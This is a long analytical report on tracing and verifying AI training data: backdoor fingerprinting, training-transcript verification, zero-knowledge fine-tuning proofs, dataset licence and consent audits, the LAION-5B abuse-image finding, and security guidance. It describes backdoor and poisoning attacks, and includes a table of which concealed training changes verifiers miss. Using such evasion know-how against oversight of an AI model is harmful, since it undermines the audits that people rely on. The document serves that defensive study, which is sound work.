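A training example's fingerprint is the pattern of activity it produces in the model's next-to-last layer. When the finished model makes a mistake, an investigator computes the fingerprint of the input and finds the training examples with the same label whose fingerprints are closest. The source field identifies the participant to ask for the original files, and the hash shows whether the files handed over are the same ones that participant submitted for training.

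Gu and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model with a backdoor, which made it identify any face with a certain stamp in the corner as the actor A.J. Buckley. For a stamped photograph of the director Ridley Scott, all nine of the closest training images were poisoned. For the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, the closest nine also included three photographs of women mislabelled as Buckley. When the team checked the 1,000 images listed under Buckley's name in the original dataset, only 49.7% showed him. Another 24.3% were plainly mislabelled, and the remaining links were dead. An investigator who assumed that every bad example came from an attacker would therefore have mistaken some labelling errors for poisoning.

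Gu and colleagues treat similarity between fingerprints as a sign of cause, but without retraining, the similarity shows only resemblance. Their experiment also used a poisoned model that other researchers had released, so it tested the fingerprints but not the protected training.

CalTrain can't run a whole large network in an enclave at full speed, because SGX enclaves at the time had only 128 megabytes of protected memory and no access to graphics processors. It keeps the first layers inside, where they handle the private data, and runs the rest outside. On an 18-layer network, training took 6% longer with two convolutional layers inside and 22% longer with all ten. Those tests ran on an ordinary desktop processor, and the slowdown would be much larger compared with training on graphics processors. Gu and colleagues expected chip makers to add enclaves to graphics processors, and Nvidia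 has since done so for its data-centre models.

The split also weakens the record, because attestation covers only the layers inside the enclave. The server's owner could alter the other layers or train them further on undisclosed data. An enclave containing the whole training program could support all four claims, provided that the code accepts only signed files from a published list. The outsider would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and CalTrain does not cover attacks that extract secrets from an enclave by observing its timing or memory use. The prototype also skipped remote attestation because of a licensing problem and ran as if it had succeeded.

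### Rerunning parts of the training

An outsider who doesn't trust the developer's hardware can repeat the training and compare the results. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that doing this in full for every model would require a government to have as much computing power as all the developers together. They propose a method that takes less computation, in which the developer hands over a transcript (the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training) and a verifier looks for signs that it is false.

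The idea comes from proof-of-learning, a way for developers to show that they own a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how a proof-of-learning verifier picks a few segments of the training run, starts from the saved weights at the beginning of each, trains on the listed data and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Proof-of-learning only has to stop cheats who use less computing power than the original training took, but Choi and colleagues want to stop a developer who is willing to use more.

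Such a developer could start from weights that are already close to the finished model, or craft and reorder examples so that training leads to that model. The developer therefore has to hash every example and then hash all the results together with one random number. The final hash determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in a document changes the whole order, so the developer can't tailor an example to the weights the model will have when it trains on that example. Choi and colleagues argue that finding a convenient starting point under this rule is extremely hard, but they don't prove it.

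The main test relies on short-term memory. Just after a language model trains on a text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the effect then fades. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the verifier computes

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on *d*

If the transcript is true, *M* is on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and in Pythia models with up to a billion. The pattern was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when updates are smaller. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run.

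The same effect can show that a developer skipped some of the data it listed. Suppose the verifier finds the 10% of held-out texts whose *M* rose least over a segment, then counts the listed training texts whose *M* rose as little. If the developer had skipped half of the listed texts, the skipped texts would behave like held-out ones, so at least 5% of the list should fall in this range. If only 1% does, the developer skipped at most about 10% of the list.

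| What the developer hides | What the verifier finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined together | A jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier data | Caught |
| Invented checkpoints, made by averaging real ones | No peak in memory where there should be one | Caught |
| Listed data that it skipped | Too many listed texts look unseen, even at 5% skipped | Flagged, then confirmed by retraining |
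| Extra data throughout the run | Retrained segments end at different weights | Probably caught |
| A lot of extra data in one segment | An unusually large change in the weights | Flagged, then confirmed by retraining |
| A little extra data in a few segments | Nothing unusual | Missed |
| Small direct edits to the weights | Nothing unusual | Missed |

Extra data is the hardest to detect, because the verifier can't test whether the model memorized text the verifier has never seen. It has to retrain segments, which takes far more than 1.3% of the original computing power. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so retraining three takes a sixth of the original computing power. If the developer had hidden data in nine segments, checking three at random would detect it about 90% of the time. If the developer had hidden data in only one, the chance would be one in six, unless the change in the weights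 revealed it.

A backdoor needs much less extra data than the tests added. The smallest addition tested was 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens of program code. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used held about 420,000 tokens, less than one batch of this GPT-2 run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect planted backdoors or copyright violations on this scale. However, if an outside provider supplied the poisoned documents without the developer's knowledge, they would be in the transcript, and the verifier could look for them there.

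Verification is difficult partly because repeated runs on ordinary hardware don't end at exactly the same weights. The verifier has to allow a margin for these differences, and a small addition to the training data can go undetected within it. Open-1B avoids this because an outsider can reproduce any of its training steps bit for bit, so replaying a segment would reveal even one extra document that affected it. But the outsider would have to replay the whole run to rule out additions everywhere.

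The protocol doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own examples during training and the developer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. Developers of large models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in post-training, so such transcripts would leave much of that phase unchecked.

### Proving each update without showing the data

Choi and colleagues' verifier has to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting one party convince another, without revealing the inputs, that it carried out a calculation correctly. The earlier systems zkDL and Kaizen applied such proofs to neural network training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, October 2025) reports a version for fine-tuning language models.

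Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the starting model, a hash of the training settings and the root of a Merkle tree. Each leaf of the tree combines an example with its source, its licence and a hash of the code that processed it. For every update, the developer then proves that the batch came from the tree, that the gradients are correct to within a small tolerance, and that the optimiser changed the weights as the settings require. Software combines these proofs into a single proof for the whole run, which fails if the developer trains on an example outside the tree or skips an update.

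The proof can also enforce limits on groups of examples. In one test, the policy allowed at most 5% of the examples in a pass to have a medical label. An auditor could confirm compliance without seeing any of the text. The same method could limit how much any one source contributes, although the proof would rely on the labels the developer entered.

| Measure, with 2,048-token texts | Smaller adapter (rank 8) | Larger adapter (rank 16) |
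|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one update | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Time to verify the final proof | 181 milliseconds | 183 milliseconds |
| Rise in perplexity | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, depending on the proof system. Verifying it takes very little computation, and the developer does nearly all the work. Akgül and colleagues describe a pass through the data as 10,000 updates. Proving these one after another with the smaller adapter would take about 47 hours. But a pass through their main dataset of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, would need only 3,125 updates, which would take about 15 hours to prove. Several machines can share the proving.

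These timings need independent confirmation. They are also hard to compare with those of other systems, because the paper doesn't name the language model or give its size. The method trains only LoRA adapters, and the paper's estimate of the computation required grows with the size of the adapters and the length of the text. But the adapters' gradients also depend on calculations through the frozen layers, which hold most of the weights, and the estimate has no term for checking those calculations. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that proving updates to all of a model's weights still takes a lot of computation.

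The proof supports the fourth claim only from the starting model onwards. It does not cover the data used to train the starting model. That model may already contain a backdoor that survives the fine-tuning, as some backdoors did in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

### False entries, missing entries and exposed providers

A signature can be valid even when the statement it covers is false. Even C2PA's own example manifest contains an error. The text says that a model's structure is in an XML file and its weights are in a binary file, but the sample entries swap the two formats. Anyone could sign that manifest, and it would pass every check. So would 5,000 poisoned answers signed by a contractor, or by a thief with the contractor's key.

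Stokes and colleagues rely on the signer's identity to deal with this. They argue that it is easier to establish who signed datasets and models because there are far fewer of them than photographs and videos on the web. This is reasonable for published datasets from known organisations, but much less so for a crawl, which is signed by the crawler's operator and not by the people who wrote its billion pages. Gu and colleagues accept that registered participants may send poisoned data, and use fingerprints to identify those participants afterwards. This requires participants to hand over the suspicious originals. A guilty participant may refuse, though refusing would itself look suspicious.

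Missing entries are harder to deal with than false ones, because there is no entry to check. If a developer sorts the leaves of its Merkle tree, it can prove that an article is absent by showing the two neighbouring leaves that the article's hash would fall between. But this proves only that the exact text is not in the list. A copy with one altered comma has a different hash and could be elsewhere in the tree, and the developer may have trained on files it never listed.

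*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a hardware-based check in which a data centre would log snapshots of model weights during training and the developer would have to supply a transcript that accounts for each one. An unlisted training run would leave snapshots that the developer couldn't explain. The check works only if the verifier can recognise false transcripts, so it too can miss small additions of data. Even a complete list of the training data leaves out the data used to train any model that wrote some of the examples.

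More complete records also expose more about providers. A log that lists someone as a participant in an ADHD study reveals something about their health. Merkle proofs can also leak information about other records. The proof for record 3 contains the hash of record 4, so whoever receives it can test guesses about record 4's contents. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

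Developers have reason to keep a training transcript secret because it contains their data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer hand over only hashes at first, and that the checks run on an isolated cluster both sides trust. If the verifier lacks suitable hardware, they suggest that the developer retrain a chosen segment and save more checkpoints, until the pieces are small enough for the verifier to repeat. Neither suggestion has been tested in an experiment.

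Verifiable Fine-Tuning can hide even which examples went into each batch, which adds about 6% to the proving time. An outsider then can't replay the batches and has to rely on the proof alone. Akgül and colleagues suggest hiding batches of private data and leaving batches of public data open for anyone to replay.

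## What audits of real training datasets have found

Most datasets developers use today have no signed manifest or tamper-evident log, so anyone tracing their origins has to reconstruct their history from papers, web pages and archived copies of websites. Researchers have done this for several thousand public datasets and found that ordinary copying and merging erase a great deal of information about sources, even without an attacker.

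### Licences traced by hand

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collective of researchers, documents training data. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, which contained 1,858 text datasets. The researchers criticize developers for treating each collection as a single dataset, although each is the product of repeated copying, merging and relicensing.

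The audit concentrated on licences, which are useful for measuring how well metadata survives because several websites list them for the same dataset. The auditors worked in four steps:

1. Collect every licence listed for the dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, in its paper, and in the collection that contains it.
2. Look for a licence that the creators gave to the data itself, not to the accompanying code.
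3. Record the type of licence, or "unspecified" if there is none.
4. Classify the dataset by what the licence allows, using the strictest terms if there are several licences.

The auditors found a licence for 69% of the datasets. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for 72%, 69% and 70% respectively. The paper reports that the three sites were too permissive in 29%, 27% and 16% of cases, but these figures include restricted datasets for which a site listed no licence. The paper's counts allow a clearer comparison for the 432 datasets that the auditors found were limited to non-commercial or academic use.

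| Site | Listed as open to commercial use | No licence listed | Listed as restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 58 | 374 | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 122 | 217 | 93 |
| Papers with Code | 7 | 256 | 169 |

Missing licences were much more common than wrong ones. Even so, Hugging Face listed 28% of the restricted datasets as open to commercial use, so a developer who filtered by its labels would have included those datasets. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistake the licence on a repository's code for a licence on the data.

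Some of the restrictions are debatable. The audit treats OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. These terms make up 12.3% of the licences in the audit, and it is unclear whether they bind someone who only downloaded the generated text.

Volunteers also read about 500 papers to find out where the text originally came from. Wikipedia was the most common source, used in about 15% of datasets. For 7% of datasets, the volunteers could trace the text only to an undisclosed scrape of the web. When they did find a source, they usually identified a site such as Reddit (6.2%) rather than the people who wrote the posts. Knowing the site is enough to check its terms of service, but not to find an attacker who posted from a few of its accounts.

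### Restrictions that the dataset's licence leaves out

A dataset's licence may be correct and still omit conditions set by the original source. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video datasets. It compared each dataset's licence with the terms of the websites and AI models that supplied the data.

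| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Datasets with no documented licence | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| Tokens or hours in datasets with a restricted source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Tokens or hours where the licence is permissive or missing but a source is restricted | 79% | 55% | 65% |

For speech and video, much of the gap comes from YouTube, which supplied 69% of the speech data and 71% of the video data. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders from crawling it, even if the uploader chose a permissive licence for a video. For text, the restrictions often come from AI companies' rules about their models' output.

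The share of text that comes from restricted sources is probably much lower than 99.8%, because the audit appears to count all of a dataset's tokens as restricted if any of its sources is restricted. Encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied over 1 trillion of the 2.1 trillion text tokens, and Wikipedia allows commercial reuse.

Merging datasets makes it hard to separate data licensed for commercial use from data that isn't. Longpre and colleagues found 60% more text datasets with commercial licences when they counted datasets individually than when they counted by collection. Most collections don't show which parts have which licence, so a cautious developer has to reject usable data along with the rest. A developer who needed to remove a poisoned source from a collection would face the same difficulty.

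Records of generated data were also poor. The most common generator listed for synthetic text datasets was "ChatGPT" with no version, which accounted for 15% of them. That isn't enough to establish whether a teacher and student model share a base model, which strongly affects how easily hidden traits pass between them. Such gaps matter more as generated text becomes more common. Relative to the amount of encyclopedia text, it grew from less than 0.1% in 2020 to 10% by 2024.

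The auditors chose datasets using downloads, citations, surveys and expert advice, so obscure datasets are probably under-represented. They had little information about how often developers train on each dataset, and they could not audit private datasets.

### Permission that changes after the crawl

Website owners can also change their terms after a crawler has copied their pages. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied such changes in *Consent in Crisis* among the sources of C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three text corpora derived from Common Crawl. They examined the roughly 4,000 domains that supplied the most text and another 10,000 chosen at random from the 10.1 million domains that all three corpora share.

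They used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of past web pages, to collect monthly copies of each domain's terms of service and robots.txt file from January 2016 to April 2024. A robots.txt file states which pages automatic crawlers may fetch.

In mid-2023, about 1% of the corpora's tokens came from domains that completely barred the crawler of at least one AI company or web archive. By April 2024, that share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Terms of service restricted the use of 45% to 55% of all tokens, though this estimate is much less certain. The estimate for RefinedWeb was 52.8%, plus or minus 30 percentage points.

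A domain counts as restricted even if it bars only one of these organisations, and owners treated the organisations very differently. Among the largest C4 domains, those that barred OpenAI's crawlers supplied 25.9% of the tokens, while those that barred Meta's supplied 4.1%.

C4's pages come from an April 2019 crawl, years before many of these restrictions appeared. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether the earlier absence of a restriction amounted to consent. To settle that for a particular page, an auditor would need the terms that applied on the day of capture, but neither the standard archive format nor FineWeb's rows have a field for them.

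The auditors therefore relied on a separate archive and had to leave out domains it hadn't kept. Later audits may be harder, because some sites now bar the Internet Archive's crawler too. In the sample of large C4 domains, those sites supplied 3.2% of the tokens.

Even an exact copy of a site's instructions to crawlers can misrepresent what its owner wanted. On 4.5% of websites, the instruction file barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic does not recognise, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler it documents. The owners presumably meant to keep Anthropic out, but an automatic check of the file would record its crawler as allowed.

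### From 83 datasets to 430

Tracing datasets by hand is slow, and many datasets are built from others that are themselves mixtures. In April 2026, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used language models to follow these chains automatically. They started with 83 popular datasets for post-training and put each through four steps:

1. **Check the dataset.** The program confirms that the dataset is available on Hugging Face and works out its release date. It doesn't look for the sources of datasets released before 2020.
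2. **Collect the documentation.** Language models read the dataset's description, find links to code repositories, blog posts and papers, and fetch their contents.
3. **Identify the sources.** Other models list the datasets used to build this one, how its creators used them, the supporting evidence, and a confidence level. Their instructions tell them to ignore datasets mentioned only as benchmarks or for comparison.
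4. **Merge and repeat.** Another model combines the lists and matches informal names to Hugging Face identifiers. It deletes links with too little evidence and links where the source is newer than the dataset supposedly built from it. Each newly found source then goes through the same steps.

People review the links that the models are unsure about. The process identified 971 links among 430 datasets. FineWeb alone has links to 111 sources, and the four collections with the most sources account for 314 links, almost a third of the total.

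Caco-1.3M, a dataset for teaching models to reason, contains 1,672 of the 4,406 problems (37.95%) in Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics. Its creators did not list Omni-MATH as a source. The problems came through two other datasets, DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset, which contains 79.48% of the benchmark, and Big-Math-RL-Verified, which contains 57.97%. A model trained on Caco could therefore do well on Omni-MATH partly because the questions were in its training data.

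Seven of the eight people who wrote the Caco paper also worked on *Tracing the Roots*. If researchers this interested in data lineage can miss the overlap in their own dataset, other developers probably miss many more. The benchmark problems are harmless as training text, but poisoned examples could enter a dataset the same way. A developer who checked only the datasets that Caco's creators used directly might not discover who supplied the examples in them.

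Li and colleagues found that 46.48% of another dataset, open-instruct-v1, was redundant, counting only examples whose instruction, input and output all matched exactly. The dataset includes both Self-Instruct and Alpaca, which they trace back to Self-Instruct. Of the 83 starting datasets, 17 had redundancy above 1%.

These two cases are strong evidence against treating a dataset as a self-contained unit. Such copying breaks the independence that both the textbook guarantee and the source-aware filters rely on.

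Leaked test questions also affect how developers compare datasets. *OpenDataArena* (2025), an earlier project from the same laboratory in Shanghai, fine-tuned models on more than 120 datasets, one at a time, in more than 600 training runs, and ranked the datasets by the models' performance. Everything except the dataset stays the same, but the comparison is fair only if the datasets don't contain the test questions. Omni-MATH is one of the project's benchmarks, so a dataset like Caco could rank highly because of leaked questions. *OpenDataArena* also includes a tool for exploring how datasets are related, which could help catch such leaks.

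A link between two datasets does not show how much data passed from one to the other. Only 2.77% of the problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark appear in Light-R1-SFTData, although the two are linked both directly and through two other datasets. Li and colleagues measured overlap by exact matching, which misses reworded problems, so the true overlap in Caco and the other datasets could be higher. The links are most useful for deciding which datasets to compare, since comparing every pair would take far more computation.

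### What the documentation cannot reveal

The language models in this pipeline read what creators wrote about their datasets, so they cannot find a source that the creators forgot to mention or hid, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A careful attacker would leave the poisoned source out of the documentation.

The paper lists 31 "root" datasets, which have no known source, and uses them to build a more varied training set. Two of them are called "openr1_hard" and "GPT4-LLM-Cleaned", names that suggest they are a subset and a cleaned version of other datasets. Some roots in the graph may therefore have sources that the documentation doesn't record.

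The graph also has no entries for the models that generated data. Two datasets written by the same teacher model can therefore look unrelated, even though the model could have passed a hidden trait into both.

At least one date in the paper is wrong. It gives FineWeb's release date as September 2021, but the crème brûlée page in FineWeb was captured in October 2021, and Hugging Face's paper on the dataset came out in 2024. The pipeline uses dates to delete impossible links, so a wrong date could remove a true link or keep a false one. The pipeline may also record that data was copied directly when a creator says only that a dataset is "based on" another and the model can't determine how.

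Human review should catch some of these errors, but Li and colleagues don't appear to have measured how many of the 971 links are correct. The graph as a whole is therefore better treated as a set of leads to check. The exact matches in Caco and open-instruct-v1 are stronger evidence because anyone can download the datasets and repeat the comparison.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The most serious discovery in a public training dataset came from an audit of LAION-5B. This dataset lists the web addresses of about 5.85 billion images, with text descriptions, which the non-profit LAION extracted from Common Crawl. Developers used it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

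*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023) reports more than 3,200 suspected images, of which over 1,000 were later confirmed.

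According to *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026), the Stanford team used cryptographic hashes, perceptual hashes and a nearest-neighbour search, which finds similar images. The researchers did not view the material themselves. IT World Canada reports that they sent matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

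LAION responded that its dataset contained only links, not images, and that it had filtered out illegal content before release. It also took its datasets offline while it checked them (Fortune, 2023). In August 2024, it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version made with the Canadian centre, the Stanford group and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (LAION, 2024).

*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that 2,236 links were removed from the dataset because they matched lists of more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and web addresses. Nobody had to open the images to make the comparison. The number isn't directly comparable with the 3,200 suspected images, because it counts only links that matched the lists.

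This repair was possible because each row lists an image's web address. Investigators can use the address to find the site that hosted the image, though not necessarily who uploaded it. If LAION had distributed only the images, investigators could have used the same hashes to identify illegal files, but not to find where they came from.

However, the repair did not affect copies people had already made. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset would have abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary steps to prevent it. Removing a link from LAION-5B also doesn't remove it from other datasets that include it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes DataComp CommonPool, another list of web images made from Common Crawl, which overlaps substantially with LAION-5B.

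Developers who used LAION-5B did not necessarily all train on the same images, since each had to download them separately and could apply its own filters. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). An outsider would need the company's own record of the files it used to check this. The audit shows that the illegal images were available through the list, but not which of them any particular model trained on.

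The Stanford report nevertheless recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Runway, which had worked with Stability AI, later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Complete training records would have let a developer check whether each model had been trained on the images that investigators identified. Without them, the options were to withdraw a whole model or rely on its developer's account of the filtering.

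The counts are also likely too low, because the researchers examined only a small portion of the material, according to Axios, and hash lists cover only images that investigators already know about. These lists don't help find ordinary photographs used without permission. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* reports that LAION-5B also contained pictures of children from Brazil and Australia, many labelled with names, ages and locations. Finding such pictures requires examining the images and captions themselves.

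### Why closed datasets escape these audits

Outsiders could do these audits because developers had published the datasets or described them in detail. They usually have much less information about closed datasets. Stability AI disclosed that early versions of Stable Diffusion trained on LAION data, but it described the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, only as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), which quotes this description, suggests that developers may have become secretive because of the scrutiny that followed earlier disclosures.

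Comparing open and closed datasets by the number of problems found is risky. Because LAION published its list, others could discover the abuse images and help remove the links. A company with a private list could have the same images and receive no complaints. Private datasets aren't necessarily worse, since some companies may check their data more thoroughly than LAION did, but outsiders can't tell. Membership inference can sometimes suggest that a model trained on a particular text, but it can't reconstruct a dataset's sources or count the bad examples.

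The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda. A chatbot's citation of one of these sites does not show that the network's pages shaped the model's training. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so the page may have entered the conversation only after the user asked the question. Longpre and colleagues explain in their study of web consent that OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect training data and another, ChatGPT-User, to fetch pages during a conversation. Blocking GPTBot would not necessarily stop ChatGPT from finding and citing a page.

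A fairer test would be to ask the same question with web search off. If the model still repeated the claim, it probably learned the claim in training, but perhaps not from the Pravda network. The network's sites republish other people's material, so the model could have been trained on the original or another copy.

With an open dataset, an investigator can search for the network's domains and for copies of its articles elsewhere. Developers could then train models with and without those pages and see whether the answers change. For a closed model, only the developer can do this.

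## What security agencies and laws ask developers to record

A developer can trace a false claim back to a website only if it kept the right records. Security agencies have published detailed advice on which records to keep, and the EU and California have passed disclosure laws. The agencies' advice is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. The laws are binding but require much less detail.

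### The joint guidance of May 2025

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives the most detailed official advice on recording changes to training data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. In its press release, the NSA (2025) "encouraged" them to adopt the practices, but the guidance is voluntary and has no penalties.

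The agencies advise developers to track where data came from and log its path through the AI system. The record should be a signed, append-only ledger, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. In practice, a developer would do the following:

1. Check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and sign it on arrival.
2. Use hashes to detect changes during storage and transfer.
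3. Have whoever revises the data sign the new version.
4. Store each permanently altered item, such as a cropped image, as a new entry with a note of the change.
5. Verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

The last three steps, like the manifests that Stokes and colleagues proposed, protect only against changes made after signing, so the first step matters most. The agencies admit that nobody can yet prescribe a precise method for filtering out malicious data, and they call this filtering a "best-effort endeavor".

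The agencies also don't define "source". A developer could record "Common Crawl" as the origin of a billion pages and claim to have followed the advice, although that entry would not help anyone find who had poisoned any of those pages. The agencies treat missing metadata as a security risk and advise checking that metadata is complete before training, but a source field that contains "Common Crawl" in every row would pass that check.

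An append-only ledger makes it awkward to remove data that a provider withdraws. The agencies accept that developers may need to delete old material that is no longer relevant, but don't explain how to reconcile this with a permanent record. One solution is to delete the text and keep its hash, which preserves the history.

The agencies advise organisations that build on someone else's model to ask its developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a developer who never looked for poisoned data can sign it honestly. The agencies partly address this by adding that developers should ideally provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work.

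### Advice on web data

For lists of image links such as COYO-700M, the agencies adopt Carlini and colleagues' proposal to record a hash for every raw item. They don't mention how many harmless images a strict hash check can discard. They also advise curators to download the data again from time to time and review any changes.

In their advice on Wikipedia snapshots, the agencies also largely follow Carlini and colleagues, but warn that reviewers may miss subtle changes that look valid but affect a model.

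Ordinary web crawls are harder to protect, because no curator has approved an original version to hash. The agencies consider lists of trusted domains "ad-hoc and insufficient" and recommend consensus instead. For example, a developer could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. The agencies advise organisations that can't check the data properly not to use web crawls until better trust infrastructure exists. Taken literally, this would rule out Common Crawl for many small developers.

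Consensus works as a defence only if the developer counts the sites that carry an item before removing duplicates, and saves the count. The same guidance recommends deduplication without mentioning this, and a pipeline like FineWeb's would lose the count. Agreement between sites is also weak evidence if they copied from one another, and a network of propaganda sites can produce it deliberately. Most importantly, the rule would discard legitimate pages that exist in only one place, such as an original recipe.

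In May 2025, the agencies also suggested adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. Experiments by Souly and colleagues later that year suggest that developers shouldn't rely on this to stop backdoors.

### Supply-chain guidance and contracts

The NSA also endorsed later Australian-led guidance on the AI supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published it on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. The NSA joined the update, along with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The additions include advice to quarantine and test outside data before moving it to internal systems, according to the list of changes in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026).

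The guidance tells organisations to "require and maintain" an AI bill of materials, which lists the components of an AI system. Here, "require" means that buyers should demand the list from their suppliers. The agencies also advise buyers to put security requirements in contracts and to choose models whose bills of materials list the sources of their training data. Each organisation decides which measures to prioritise.

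The Australian Cyber Security Centre states more explicitly than the 2025 guidance that hashes and signatures don't detect tampering that happened before a dataset was published. It says that lineage tracking that shows every change since a dataset's creation is still "in development". A developer can log its own processing today, but it can't reconstruct steps that earlier handlers didn't record.

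This guidance offers little evidence that attackers are already poisoning training data. A short case study mentions joint reporting that confirmed such attacks and research that found several victims, but it names no victim, attacker or dataset. The experiments on poisoning are a better reason to keep records.

Companies can impose some of this advice on their suppliers by contract. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) recommends a data acquisition policy that requires provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for every third-party dataset. The policy would also require vendors to verify that their data is intact and lawfully sourced. A vendor that agrees to such a clause is legally bound by it, even though the government's guidance remains voluntary.

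Bills of materials are becoming a condition of some government work. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025), companies interested in Golden Dome, the US missile defence programme, will need to document components throughout their supply chains. This requirement covers software, but a government could ask for training data records in the same way.

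In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Sherman (2025) argues for checking suppliers more generally, under the slogan "Know Your Supplier". He draws on supply-chain due diligence in areas such as finance and export controls. He finds that ordinary security measures can handle many risks to AI data. Encryption and access controls, for example, can prevent theft, but they don't stop poisoning, because a supplier with permission to deliver data can deliver poisoned data. Guarding against poisoning requires filtering the data and testing the model for backdoors, and a buyer should check that its suppliers do both.

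This approach suits a developer that buys answers from 20 contractors, because the developer can find out who owns each company, how the company vets its workers, and what happens after a break-in. No developer can do this for the millions of domains in a web crawl. Vetting also won't reveal that a reputable supplier was hacked afterwards, so the developer still needs to record which examples each supplier delivered.

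### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is an ingredients list for a program. If researchers find a flaw in one component, every organisation with an SBOM can check whether its software contains it. An AI bill of materials would ideally let them do the same for a poisoned dataset.

On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials. Agencies from the seven G7 countries worked on them with the European Commission. The elements cover the bill of materials itself, the AI system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The document describes them as "not mandatory", but France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, called them "minimum requirements" in its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

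The record for each dataset has ten fields: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship and licence.

The developer computes one hash over the dataset file, so a mismatch doesn't show which document has changed. If the dataset is only a list of links to images, the hash covers just the list, so it wouldn't reveal swapped images. The 2025 joint guidance avoids both problems by calling for a hash of every raw item.

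The **provenance** field covers the organisations that contributed data, how the developer collected it, and how people processed and labelled it. The examples of collection methods include "web crawling", so a developer could fill in the field without naming any websites. For synthetic data, the field covers the methods used to create it. The G7 group doesn't specifically ask for the generating model's exact version or base model here, though a careful developer would give both because they help predict whether hidden traits could pass to a new model. A separate field for each model in the system does cover that model's predecessors, including any used for fine-tuning or distillation.

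The definition of "dependency relationship" combines the software used to build the dataset with any other dataset from which it is "largely derived". Its only examples are software, such as labelling and filtering tools. A dataset that took 1% of its training examples from a poisoned collection would not be largely derived from that collection, so the developer could leave it out of the record, as creators of real datasets have done with their indirect sources.

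The G7 group says little about who should be able to see an AI bill of materials. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA and 17 partner organisations published in July 2026, covers this in more detail for software in general. Under this guidance, suppliers may restrict access, but they shouldn't prevent authorised recipients from sharing the information with one another. If a supplier leaves out a required detail, it should state whether it doesn't know it or is withholding it. A customer can treat the SBOM as incomplete if essential information is withheld.

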